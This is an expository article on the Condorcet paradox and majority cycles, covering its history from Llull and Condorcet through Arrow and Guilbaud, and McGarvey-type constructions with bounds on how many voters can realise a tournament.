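# The Condorcet paradox and the linear ordering polytope

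## Rankings, pairwise majorities and the three-way cycle

The Condorcet paradox is that, with three or more alternatives, majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter ranks the alternatives consistently from best to worst: most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. In an election with such a cycle, whichever of the three wins, more than half of the voters would have preferred a specific other candidate. The paradox also raises the mathematical question of which combinations of pairwise results an electorate can produce. Much of the answer comes from the geometry of the linear ordering polytope.

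Three voters and three alternatives are enough for an example. The notation ABC means A is ranked first, B second and C last. Voter 1's ranking is ABC, voter 2's is BCA and voter 3's is CAB.

Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C. Voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A. Each majority is two to one, and every alternative loses to another. The same cycle can occur in larger electorates, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example with a third of the group holding each ranking, which produces three majorities of two thirds.

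### Why consistent voters give inconsistent majorities

A voter who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C, because rankings are transitive. Majority preferences need not be transitive, because different voters can form the majority on each pair. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, objects to the singular phrase "cyclical majority" because a cycle always involves at least three distinct majorities with no member in common. In a three-way cycle, a voter who belonged to all three majorities would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates transitivity.

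Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, but the voters they share may not form a majority. In the example, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Only voter 1 belongs to both majorities, so only voter 1 has to prefer A to C. Voters 2 and 3 happen to prefer C to A, so C beats A by two votes to one.

Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, gives a less obvious explanation, in which the cycle is already present, hidden, in each individual ranking. Go round the circle and ask of each voter: A over B? B over C? C over A? Score +1 for yes and −1 for no. A voter with the ranking ABC scores +1, +1 and −1, which averages 1/3. Now split the three scores into two parts. The cyclic part is the average, 1/3, on each pair. The remainder is whatever is left over: 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The remainder always sums to zero, and it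 depends only on the gaps between the alternatives' Borda counts, that is, on points for position (here 1 for best, 0 for middle, −1 for worst). In a single ranking the remainder is always large enough to mask the cycle. Added over the three voters, it vanishes:

| Ranking | Scores on A over B, B over C, C over A | Cyclic part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1, +1, −1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, −4/3 |
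| BCA | −1, +1, +1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| CAB | +1, −1, +1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, −4/3, 2/3 |
| Sum | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The other three rankings (ACB, CBA and BAC) have a cyclic part of −1/3 on each pair, which favors the cycle in the opposite direction. If an electorate divides evenly between the two groups, the cyclic parts cancel. Zwicker's split holds for every possible profile, so it cannot be used to predict whether real voters will concentrate in one group. It does show that majority cycles arise from cyclic parts already present in individual rankings.

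### The vocabulary

Below, n is the number of alternatives and N is the number of voters. A ranking orders all n alternatives from best to worst without ties, so there are n! possible rankings (6 for three alternatives, 24 for four). A profile is the list of all N voters' rankings. Pairwise counts depend only on how many voters hold each ranking, so we usually don't need to know which voter holds which.

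The majority share p(A,B) is the fraction of voters who rank A above B. Since nobody is indifferent, p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1. The margin of A over B is the number of voters who rank A above B minus the number who rank B above A, and the two measures are linked by

margin of A over B = N × (2p(A,B) − 1).

In the three-voter example, every majority share in the cycle is 2/3 and every margin is 1. The same margin is a smaller majority share in a larger electorate. Among a million and one voters, a margin of 1 is a share barely above a half. Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier (2016) note in *Weighted tournament solutions* that margins are all odd when N is odd and all even when N is even. A tie is a margin of zero, which is even, so an odd number of voters can never produce one.

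When no pair ties, the results can be drawn as a tournament, a diagram with one arrow between each pair of alternatives, pointing from the majority winner to the loser. The name comes from round-robin sports tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else and no game ends in a tie. Miller warns that some authors draw the arrows the other way, so the direction is worth checking before comparing two papers. A weighted tournament is the same diagram with the margins or majority shares written on the arrows.

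A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in pairwise majority votes, and a Condorcet loser is one that loses to every other. A Condorcet cycle is a closed chain of alternatives in which each beats the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts an alternative as a Condorcet winner if it ties with some rivals and loses to none, but the stricter definition used here does not.

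A Condorcet winner need not be any voter's first choice. In a profile that Miller uses with different letters, three voters have the rankings ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D beats A, B and C by two to one each, though nobody ranks D first. A different pair of voters prefers D in each contest, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. Majorities made up of different voters therefore do not by themselves create a cycle.

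### When a missing winner means a cycle

With three alternatives and no ties, there is no Condorcet winner exactly when there is a Condorcet cycle. Suppose there is no Condorcet winner. Then some alternative beats A; call it C. Some alternative also beats C, and it must be B, because A loses to C. Some alternative beats B, and it must be A, because C loses to B. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle. Conversely, every alternative in a three-way cycle loses to another, so none of them is a Condorcet winner.

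With three candidates, there are three pairs, and the arrow between each pair can point either way, so there are eight possible diagrams, or tournaments. As Harrison-Trainor (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, six of these are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction.

For larger n, a missing winner still implies a cycle. Suppose every alternative loses to another, and consider a walk that always steps from the current alternative to one that beats it. Because there are only finitely many alternatives, the walk must eventually revisit one, which closes a cycle. The converse, that a cycle rules out a winner, fails from n = 4 onwards. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) notes that every election with transitive majorities has a Condorcet winner, but so do some elections without them.

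The profile ADBC, BDCA, CDAB is such a case. D beats A, B and C, but deleting D from the rankings leaves ABC, BCA and CAB, the original cycle. Moving D down one place in each ranking gives ABDC, BCDA and CADB. The cycle among A, B and C is unchanged, but D now loses to all three, so this electorate has a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner.

Four alternatives make six pairs and so 64 tournaments. Harrison-Trainor sorts them into four types that differ in more than the naming of the alternatives:

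| Structure | Pairwise wins of the four alternatives | Number of tournaments | Condorcet winner | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ranking | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 24 | yes | no |
| One alternative above a three-way cycle | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | yes | yes |
| A three-way cycle above one alternative | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8 | no | yes |
| A cycle through all four | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 24 | no | yes |

So 40 of the 64 contain a cycle, but only 32 lack a Condorcet winner. With four or more alternatives, a figure for how often the paradox occurs therefore depends on which of these the author counted.

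Every cycle in a tournament contains a three-way cycle among its members. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. One of A and C must beat the other. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do. In a longer cycle, the same step gives either a three-way cycle or a cycle with one fewer member, so repeating it eventually produces a three-way cycle. To find out whether a tournament has any cycle, it is therefore enough to check every set of three alternatives.

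All of this assumes that no pair ties. With ties, there may be no cycle even when no alternative beats all the others. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives an example with four voters, two ranking ABC, one BCA and one CAB. A beats B and B beats C, each by three to one, but C and A tie. Removing one of the ABC voters restores the three-voter cycle. With ties, a longer cycle also need not contain a three-way cycle. The four rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC give a cycle through all four alternatives, each beating the next by three to one, but A ties with C and B ties with D, so no three of them form a cycle.

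A three-way majority cycle is possible with any number of voters from three upwards except four. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, constructs one by dividing the voters into three factions, each smaller than half, and assigning them the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Any two factions together form a majority, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Four voters can't be divided this way, because one faction must contain at least half of them. No other choice of rankings gives four voters a cycle either. A majority of four leaves out at most one voter, so three majorities leave out at most three, and at least one voter belongs to all of them. That voter would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking allows.

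### An example with eleven voters

In the three-voter profile, all three margins are equal, and A, B and C differ only in name. A more useful example has 11 voters, of whom 5 rank ABC, 4 rank BCA and 2 rank CAB. Each faction has fewer than half the voters, so Schwartz's recipe still guarantees a cycle, but the margins now differ.

| Pair | Voters for | Voters against | Margin | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
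| A over B | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 | 3 | 7/11 |
| B over C | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 | 7 | 9/11 |
| C over A | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 | 1 | 6/11 |

A beats B and B beats C by comfortable margins, but only the five ABC voters belong to both majorities. They lose the vote between A and C by one. The cycle would break if a single BCA voter switched to BAC, because A would then beat C by six to five, still beat B, and become the Condorcet winner.

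The margins around the cycle sum to 11, so Zwicker's split has a cyclic part of 11/3 on each pair and remainders of −2/3 for A over B, 10/3 for B over C and −8/3 for C over A. The majorities still form a cycle because even the most negative remainder, −8/3, does not cancel the cyclic part.

### Patterns, strengths and frequencies

Results about cycles answer three different questions, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

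- Which patterns of arrows can occur? For n = 3 the answer is already in hand: all eight. A unanimous electorate produces any of the six rankings, the profile ABC, BCA, CAB produces one cycle, and the same three rankings turned upside down produce the other. For larger n the possible patterns multiply quickly, and it takes a construction to show which of them real profiles can reach.
- With what strengths can they occur? Here the number of voters comes in. A cycle with a margin of 9 on every arrow exists among 27 voters, with nine behind each of ABC, BCA and CAB, but it cannot exist among 11. In majority shares, the three numbers in the 11-voter example sum to exactly 2, and no electorate can push a three-way cycle beyond that, since no ranking agrees with more than two of its three arrows. With more alternatives the restrictions become much harder to list, and the linear ordering polytope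 is the tool for stating them.
- How often do they occur? Counting patterns does not settle this. Two of the eight tournaments on three alternatives are cycles, which might suggest a chance of one in four. Harrison-Trainor shows why that is too high even when every voter picks a ranking at random: each ballot is itself a ranking, so an alternative that beats one rival is more likely to beat the other as well. How often cycles turn up among actual voters, whose rankings are anything but random, is a matter for election records and surveys.

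## Who found the cycle, and when

The earliest known example of a majority cycle is in Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. Ramon Llull, a Majorcan theologian, designed elections by pairwise comparison five centuries earlier, and some accounts credit him with finding the cycle. His method can expose one, but his surviving texts contain no example of a cycle and no sign that he expected any.

### Llull's elections

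Llull (c. 1232–1316) described voting schemes in three places: the tract *Artifitium electionis personarum*, written before 1283; a chapter of his novel *Blaquerna*, from about 1283; and *De arte eleccionis*, which he dated at Paris on 1 July 1299. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001) transcribe and translate all three in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*. Scholars knew only the novel until Martin Honecker rediscovered the 1299 text in 1937. Llorenç Pérez Martínez announced the *Artifitium* in 1959. Hägele and Pukelsheim first edited it in 2001, which Electowiki's *Ramon Llull* mistakenly gives as the year of discovery.

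The *Artifitium* has the clearest rules. Sixteen members of a church chapter are both the voters and the candidates, which makes 120 pairs. For each pair, the two candidates leave the hall, the other fourteen vote, and the winner gets a dot. If the vote ties, both get one. The candidate with the most dots wins. Candidates with equal totals go to another vote, and if that also ties, they draw lots. Electing whoever wins the most pairwise contests is now called Copeland's rule, and Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, also treats Llull as its forerunner.

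The dots could have revealed a cycle. If no pair ties and there is no cycle, the results form a ranking, and the sixteen totals are 15, 14, 13 and so on down to 0. Without tied pairs, then, two equal totals prove that a cycle exists. Llull had a rule for equal totals, but this doesn't show that he knew about cycles. Fourteen voters can split seven to seven, and he had a rule for that as well, so he could have put equal totals down to tied votes. Nowhere does he describe b beating c, c beating d and d beating b. The example of this in Hägele and Pukelsheim's discussion is modern.

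The novel is harder to interpret. A nun named Natana explains an election with nine candidates and 36 pairs, in which the winner is the one with "the most votes in the most cells". McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, took this to mean adding up each candidate's votes over all her contests, which gives the same result as the Borda count. In a footnote they considered another reading, in which the winner is whoever wins the most contests. They wrote that with better evidence for this reading, Llull could be credited with discovering both Copeland's rule and cycles, but they thought it was too forced an interpretation of the text.

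The dots in the *Artifitium*, which they did not discuss, support the reading they had rejected. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer therefore credit Llull with Copeland's rule in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, but rightly do not credit him with finding the cycle, because someone can count wins without noticing that they can form a cycle.

Their main evidence is the 1299 text, in which Llull dropped most of the comparisons. Two candidates stand up, the loser sits down, and the winner faces the next candidate. Nine candidates need only eight votes instead of 36. Suppose that b beats c, c beats d and d beats b. If b and c go first, b wins, then loses to d, and d takes the office. If c and d go first, c wins, then loses to b, and b takes it. The last to enter wins both times, and the electors never hold the third vote, which would reveal the cycle. McLean and colleagues infer that if Llull had discovered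 cycles, he would not have moved to a procedure that hides them. This is an argument from silence, though a fairly good one. Hägele and Pukelsheim suggest that he made the change to save time, since they estimate that the 120 votes of the *Artifitium* would have taken 10 to 20 hours.

Llull also had a reason not to look for cycles. He saw an election as a way to find the candidate whom God judged worthiest. Hägele and Pukelsheim show by example that if there is one true ranking, and enough voters judge each comparison correctly, all of Llull's schemes elect the same person and the pairwise results reproduce that ranking.

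Nicholas of Cusa, who owned the only known copy of the 1299 text and probably made it himself, may have hinted at the problem in the 1430s. He proposed electing the Holy Roman Emperor by points for position, which is the Borda count, and wrote that his method took in all the comparisons and "syllogismi" an elector could make. McLean and colleagues think he may have meant the step from "A over B" and "B over C" to "A over C", which pairwise voting does not always preserve, but a single word is weak evidence for this reading.

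### Condorcet's sixty voters

Condorcet's *Essai* (in English, the *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*) is a treatise on how likely a vote is to give the right answer. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues, 2023) cites pages 56 to 61 for the paradox. These pages are in the introduction, which is numbered in roman numerals. Barnett translates the cycle from page lxj (61) in *The French Connection*.

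Condorcet begins with sixty voters, of whom 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. In his opening example, the full rankings are 23 ACB, 19 BCA, 16 CBA and 2 CAB. C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, although C has the fewest first places. He uses this example to argue against electing whoever has the most first places. He then keeps the number of first places for each candidate but changes the rest of the rankings. Guilbaud's *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation* (1952) gives the new rankings as 23 ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA.

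| Pair | Voters for | Voters against | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 23 + 10 = 33 | 27 | 0.55 |
| B over C | 23 + 17 + 2 = 42 | 18 | 0.70 |
| C over A | 17 + 10 + 8 = 35 | 25 | 0.58 |

Condorcet's example contains the cycle, but the version with three voters and two-thirds majorities came later, although Akello-Egwell and colleagues describe Condorcet's own majorities as two-thirds. In his example, the three majority shares sum to about 1.83 instead of the maximum of 2, because the ten voters who ranked the candidates BAC or CBA each agree with only one of the three majorities.

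Condorcet treated an election result as a system of propositions such as "A is better than B". He worked out that n candidates allow 2^(n(n−1)/2) such systems, of which only n! are free of contradiction.

Condorcet used propositions because he saw voters as judges who are more often right than wrong. On this view, a proposition that 15 people affirm and 10 deny is probably true. A cycle is then three propositions that are each probably true but cannot all be true, and the task is to find the consistent opinion most likely to be correct. Condorcet saw contradictions as a sign that the voters were uncertain. He noted that none can arise when one candidate has more than half of the first places, or when a proposition needs "a plurality of one third" to pass. If he meant a lead of one third of the votes, each winning share must be above 2/3, and three such shares would sum to more than 2, which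 no electorate can produce. This safeguard works only for three candidates, since the four-voter cycle in the previous section has majority shares of 3/4.

### Dropping the weakest propositions

Condorcet gives two instructions for dealing with a contradictory result. In the introduction he says to accept the propositions in order, starting with the largest majority, and to stop as soon as they give a result. In the body of the book he says to delete the propositions with the smallest majorities, one after another, and adopt what remains. The two instructions agree when there are three candidates. In the sixty-voter cycle the weakest proposition is "A is better than B", and without it the ranking is BCA, so B wins.

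With four candidates, it is no longer clear what Condorcet meant. For example, 27 voters might rank three of the candidates as follows: 10 rank them ABC, 9 BCA and 8 CAB. If 14 of these voters put a fourth candidate, D, first and the other 13 put D last, D beats each of the others by 14 to 13 and is the Condorcet winner. A beats B by 18 to 9, B beats C by 19 to 8, and C beats A by 17 to 10, so the full set of propositions is contradictory. Deleting the weakest propositions first removes D's three victories and then "C is better than A", which leaves A over B over C, with D unranked. If we start from the strongest propositions instead, B over C and A over B already rank three candidates, and Condorcet does not say whether to stop there or to skip C's victory over A and continue until D is ranked.

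Barnett notes that Condorcet never worked an example that would settle the matter. Isaac Todhunter, the Victorian historian of probability, complained that the book's obscurity and self-contradiction were without parallel. Guilbaud thought Condorcet was looking for the consistent opinion supported by the most votes, and H. P. Young argued in 1988 that he meant the most probable ranking. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* compares Young's interpretation with those of four other scholars. Young's interpretation fits Condorcet's stated aim well, but the instruction to delete propositions does not imply it by itself.

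### Forgotten, and found again

Few people read the *Essai*. Monjardet (2005), in *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, names Daunou, Lhuilier and Lacroix among the early exceptions. Daunou objected that there may be no clear majority opinion when the propositions conflict. He also wrote in 1803 that such conflicts were far from rare, though according to Monjardet his calculations were wrong. Todhunter gave the *Essai* a chapter in his 1865 history but dismissed the work on contradictory systems as "of too little value to detain us any longer".

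Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered the cycle independently. Barnett traces his interest to election decisions by the faculty of his college, Christ Church. McLean and London credit his 1876 paper, *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues*, with introducing the word "cycle". Like Condorcet's *Essai*, the paper had little influence.

E. J. Nanson's study of election methods, published in Melbourne in 1883, drew openly on Borda and Condorcet and called the results well known. Guilbaud found this when he went back to the paper, after the American economist Kenneth Arrow had named Nanson in 1951 as the discoverer of the paradox. Nanson wanted a workable election rule, and for a cycle he proposed giving up the least supported of the three propositions, much as Condorcet had. He probably knew of Condorcet through the historian Todhunter,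 who seems to have helped keep the cycle known even though he saw no value in it.

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, came to the problem in the 1940s while studying committees. His main contribution, published in 1948, was to show that cycles cannot occur when all voters judge the alternatives by their positions on a common scale, such as left to right. His 1958 book also reprinted Dodgson's paper.

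### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's example is about one procedure, majority voting on pairs. It leaves open whether some other way of combining rankings would do better. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow considered every possible rule that turns the voters' rankings into a collective one. In the form that became standard with the second edition of 1963, the conditions are:

- The rule works for every profile.
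- Its result is always a consistent ranking, though ties are allowed.
- If every voter prefers A to B, A comes above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose every preference becomes the collective preference.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least three alternatives and two voters. Pairwise majority voting fails only consistency, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count is always consistent but breaks independence. In the 11-voter example of the previous section (5 ABC, 4 BCA, 2 CAB), with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B has 13 points and A has 12. If the four BCA voters change to BAC, A overtakes B by 16 points to 13, even though no voter has changed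 their ranking of A relative to B.

One standard proof runs on Condorcet's three rankings. Call a set of voters decisive if the collective ranking puts one alternative above another whenever all of them do. The whole electorate is decisive, by the unanimity condition. Now take any decisive set of two or more voters, split it into two parts, X and Y, and let Z be everyone else. Suppose X ranks ABC, Y ranks BCA and Z ranks CAB. Everyone in X and Y prefers B to C, so B comes above C collectively. There are then two possibilities for A:

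- If A comes above C, X has got its way alone, because Y and Z both prefer C to A.
- If A does not come above C, it must come below B. Then Y has got its way alone, because X and Z both prefer A to B.

By independence, the same part would win on that pair whatever the voters thought of the third alternative. Another short argument shows that it wins on every pair, so either X or Y is decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive set of one voter, who is a dictator. Majority voting avoids a dictator only because it does not guarantee a consistent ranking.

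Arrow's original proof contained an error. According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, Arrow presented a correct version in Paris on 9 June 1952.

### Guilbaud's wider version

Georges-Théodule Guilbaud was an assistant head of the institute where Arrow gave that lecture, and his own paper appeared in the same journal issue. It drew attention to the *Essai* again and named the cycle the "Condorcet effect". Monjardet prefers this name to "paradox" because, in his view, something unavoidable is not really paradoxical.

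Guilbaud argued that majorities can contradict themselves on other yes-or-no questions whose answers constrain one another, not just on rankings. Suppose a committee has money for two of three projects, and each of its three members supports a different pair. Every project passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves more than it can pay for.

Averages can fail in a similar way, as the economist Cournot had pointed out in 1843. Guilbaud takes four right triangles, with sides 5, 12, 13; 15, 8, 17; 3, 4, 5; and 7, 24, 25. The averages of their sides are 7.5, 12 and 15, which do not form a right triangle, since the squares of the two shorter sides add up to 200.25, while the square of the longest is 225.

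Eckert and Monjardet (2010), in *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation*, reconstruct another result from Guilbaud's paper, a dictatorship theorem like Arrow's for sets of logically connected judgements. They consider its proof the first use in voting theory of ultrafilters, the structure that decisive sets form in arguments like the one above. English-speaking readers mostly missed this. A 1966 translation left out almost half of Guilbaud's paper, and Monjardet says English-speaking readers cited the paper mainly for a footnote's formula for the probability of a cycle among three alternatives in a large electorate of random voters.

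## Constructions: every pattern of majorities can arise

The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce the smallest majority cycle. McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting can produce "any preference pattern whatsoever". For every tournament on any number of alternatives, however many cycles it contains, some profile of consistent rankings has exactly those majorities.

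The proof is a recipe, which the survey *Tournament Solutions* gives in full. For each arrow from A to B, add two voters. If X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ₋₂ are the other alternatives in any order, the two voters rank

A, B, X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ₋₂

Xₙ₋₂, …, X₂, X₁, A, B.

Both voters in a couple rank A above B, which gives A a margin of 2. They disagree about every other pair, because one puts A and B above all the rest while the other puts them below, and they list the rest in opposite orders. The couple therefore creates one arrow and leaves every other margin unchanged. With one couple for every arrow, each margin is 2 in the direction drawn. A tournament has n(n−1)/2 arrows, so the construction uses n(n−1) voters. Leaving out a pair's couple makes that pair tie.

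One example is the four-way cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, with A also beating C and B beating D.

| Arrow | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | ABCD | DCAB |
| B over C | BCAD | DABC |
| C over D | CDAB | BACD |
| D over A | DABC | CBDA |
| A over C | ACBD | DBAC |
| B over D | BDAC | CABD |

Both voters in the first row and one voter from each other row rank A above B, so A beats B by seven votes to five. The other five pairs also split seven to five.

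The voters in this contrived electorate come in couples who agree only about one pair of alternatives, so the theorem shows that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs. Harrison-Trainor showed that if voters pick their rankings at random, the probability of any given tournament stays above some fixed positive number however large the electorate grows. More cyclic sets of margins are less likely, though.

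Nehring and Pivato (2010), in *Incoherent majorities*, extended the theorem from rankings to logically connected yes-or-no questions, the setting that interested Guilbaud. They proved that for various sets of such questions, majority votes on the separate questions can give any combination of answers, including contradictory ones.

### Choosing the margins

McGarvey's recipe makes every margin 2, but Debord proved in 1987 that a table of whole-number margins is realisable exactly when the margins are all even or all odd. Sprumont states the theorem in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (2024), as does Harrison-Trainor.

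We already know one direction, since every margin has the same parity as N. For the other direction, we first suppose that all the margins are even. For each arrow with a required margin of 2k, we include k copies of its couple.

If all the margins are odd, the construction begins with one voter, who can have any ranking. This voter adds 1 to the margin of each arrow that the ranking agrees with and subtracts 1 from the others. The amount missing on each arrow is then even and never negative, so couples can supply it.

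Suppose we want these margins in the four-alternative example, and start with a voter who ranks ABCD:

| Arrow | Margin wanted | From the ABCD voter | Still missing | Couples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 5 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| C over D | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| D over A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B over D | 3 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

Five couples and the first voter make 11 voters. If every margin only has to be 1, the ABCD voter gets every arrow right except D over A, and one couple corrects that arrow. The three rankings ABCD, DABC and CBDA therefore produce the same tournament as the twelve voters above. In general, this method takes 1 + 2b voters, where b is the number of arrows that the starting ranking gets wrong. Either a ranking or its reverse gets at least half the arrows right, so 1 + n(n−1)/2 voters are always enough.

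Debord's theorem does not settle which majority shares are possible, because it lets N be as large as necessary. The shares around a three-way cycle cannot sum to more than 2, however large the margins. Sprumont notes that such limits, called triangle inequalities, apply for any n, and that there are further restrictions with enough alternatives. The linear ordering polytope describes all these restrictions, and its geometry also gives another proof of McGarvey's theorem.

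### How few voters are enough

Two voters for each arrow is more than necessary. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) trace the improvements in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*. Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 voters are enough, and Fiol reduced this to n − ⌊log n⌋ + 1 in 1992. For very large n, *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings* (Erdös and Moser, 1964) gives a better bound of a constant times n/log n.

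Their idea is to create several arrows with each couple of voters. The rankings ABCDE and BAEDC both put A and B above C, D and E, and they disagree on every other pair, so those pairs cancel. These two voters create six arrows, for which McGarvey's recipe would use twelve voters. One couple can handle several such blocks if no two blocks share an alternative. The first voter lists the blocks in one order and the second in the opposite order, so that pairs from different blocks cancel too.

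Erdös and Moser proved that as long as a sizeable fraction of the arrows remains, some collection of blocks contains on the order of n log n of them. A tournament has about n²/2 arrows, so if we keep removing the largest collection, on the order of n/log n couples are enough to cover every arrow. The bound in the proof is 2¹⁶ × n/log n couples, which is larger than Stearns's n + 2 for any n that could come up in practice.

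Stearns also proved a lower bound, by counting. Each of N voters chooses among n! rankings, so there are at most (n!)^N ways to vote. If ties are allowed, each pair has three possible results, which makes 3^(n(n−1)/2) patterns. To produce all of them we need

(n!)^N ≥ 3^(n(n−1)/2).

For large n this requires N to be at least about 0.55 n/ln n, where 0.55 is half the natural logarithm of 3. So the right order of growth is n/log n, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. With 100 alternatives, the inequality requires at least 15 voters, while Stearns's construction uses 102.

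### Three voters

The smallest electorate that produces a given tournament always has an odd number of voters. As Bachmeier and colleagues explain, if the number of voters is even, every margin is even, and a tournament has no ties, so every margin is at least 2. Removing any one voter therefore leaves every majority in place.

Three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, but not every tournament on eight. Shepardson and Tovey found an exception in 2009, and Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger confirmed by computer in 2013 that there is no smaller one. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) extended the count to eleven alternatives. In the table, tournaments that differ only in the names of the alternatives count as one.

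| Alternatives | Tournaments | Produced by some three voters | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,880 | 6,784 | 98.6 |
| 9 | 191,536 | 173,862 | 90.8 |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 6,902,592 | 70.9 |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 382,625,248 | 42.3 |

The 96 exceptions on eight alternatives all contain the same arrangement of 20 arrows, and no ranking agrees with more than 13 of them. The average share of voters supporting these arrows is therefore at most 13/20, so at least one arrow has a share of 65% or less, however many voters there are. Three voters cannot produce any of these tournaments, because a majority of three is at least two, which would give every arrow a share of at least 2/3.

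Shepardson and Tovey asked whether this is the only obstacle, that is, whether three voters can produce every tournament in which some electorate, of any size, gives each arrow a share of at least 2/3. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found that they can when there are at most nine alternatives. Counterexamples exist from ten alternatives on, and there are exactly 1,013 with ten.

A larger counterexample, which is easier to describe, has eleven alternatives arranged in a circle, each beating the ones 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 places further on. Six voters can produce this tournament with every majority four to two, but no three voters can produce it. Five voters are enough, because removing any one of the six leaves every majority at four to one or three to two.

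### Five voters

The exact threshold for five voters is unknown, but two results from 2026 have narrowed the range considerably. Until then, the smallest known example of a tournament that five voters cannot produce had more than 600 million alternatives. That example relied on a theorem of Fidler (2011), which shows that every tournament produced by five voters has a group of at most twelve alternatives such that every other alternative loses to at least one member of the group. A large enough Paley tournament has no such group, so five voters cannot produce it.

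A Paley tournament arranges a prime number of alternatives in a circle, where the prime leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Each alternative beats those whose distance ahead of it leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by the prime. With seven alternatives, these distances are 1, 2 and 4. Every alternative wins the same number of contests, and the number of alternatives that both members of a pair beat is the same for every pair.

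Much smaller examples had to exist, because five voters have too few possible profiles to produce all the tournaments on 41 alternatives. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan reduced 41 to 38 by counting only tournaments in which the numbers of wins are as equal as possible. Counting doesn't identify a particular tournament that five voters cannot produce, but they also proved that the Paley tournament on 43 alternatives is one.

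Two months later, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, reduced this to 22. They also showed that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve alternatives. The smallest tournament that five voters cannot produce therefore has between 13 and 22 alternatives.

The upper limit came from a computer search that began with the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives. Bachmeier and colleagues had run a general-purpose solver on that tournament for six weeks without getting an answer. The new search fixes how the five voters rank five of the alternatives, then inserts the others into all five rankings one at a time, backing up whenever no placement gives the required majorities. There are 8,031 ways to start, which symmetry reduces to 2,591, and none can be extended to all 23 alternatives. The search took 22 hours on a laptop, and a separate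 program has checked a formal version of the proof.

Five voters cannot produce this tournament, but they can if we reverse any single arrow or delete one alternative. Other tournaments on 23 alternatives have the same perfect balance. Deleting an alternative from some of these gives eight tournaments on 22 alternatives that five voters cannot produce, and reversing an arrow in one of the eight gives a ninth.

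Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found no example on 21 alternatives, but this is weak evidence that 22 is the threshold. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ tournaments on 21 alternatives, and the search covered only special families, mostly tournaments closely related to the examples already found. For larger committees there are only counting bounds, which show that seven voters cannot produce every tournament on 63 alternatives and 21 voters cannot produce every tournament on 277.

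### How large all the majorities can be at once

McGarvey's profile gives the winner of each pair only 1/2 + 1/(n(n−1)) of the vote, or about 50.01% with 100 alternatives. *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* (Alon, 2002) shows that, for every tournament, some electorate gives each pairwise winner a share of at least 1/2 + c/√n, where c is a positive constant. For almost all tournaments, no electorate can improve on this excess over 1/2 by more than a constant factor.

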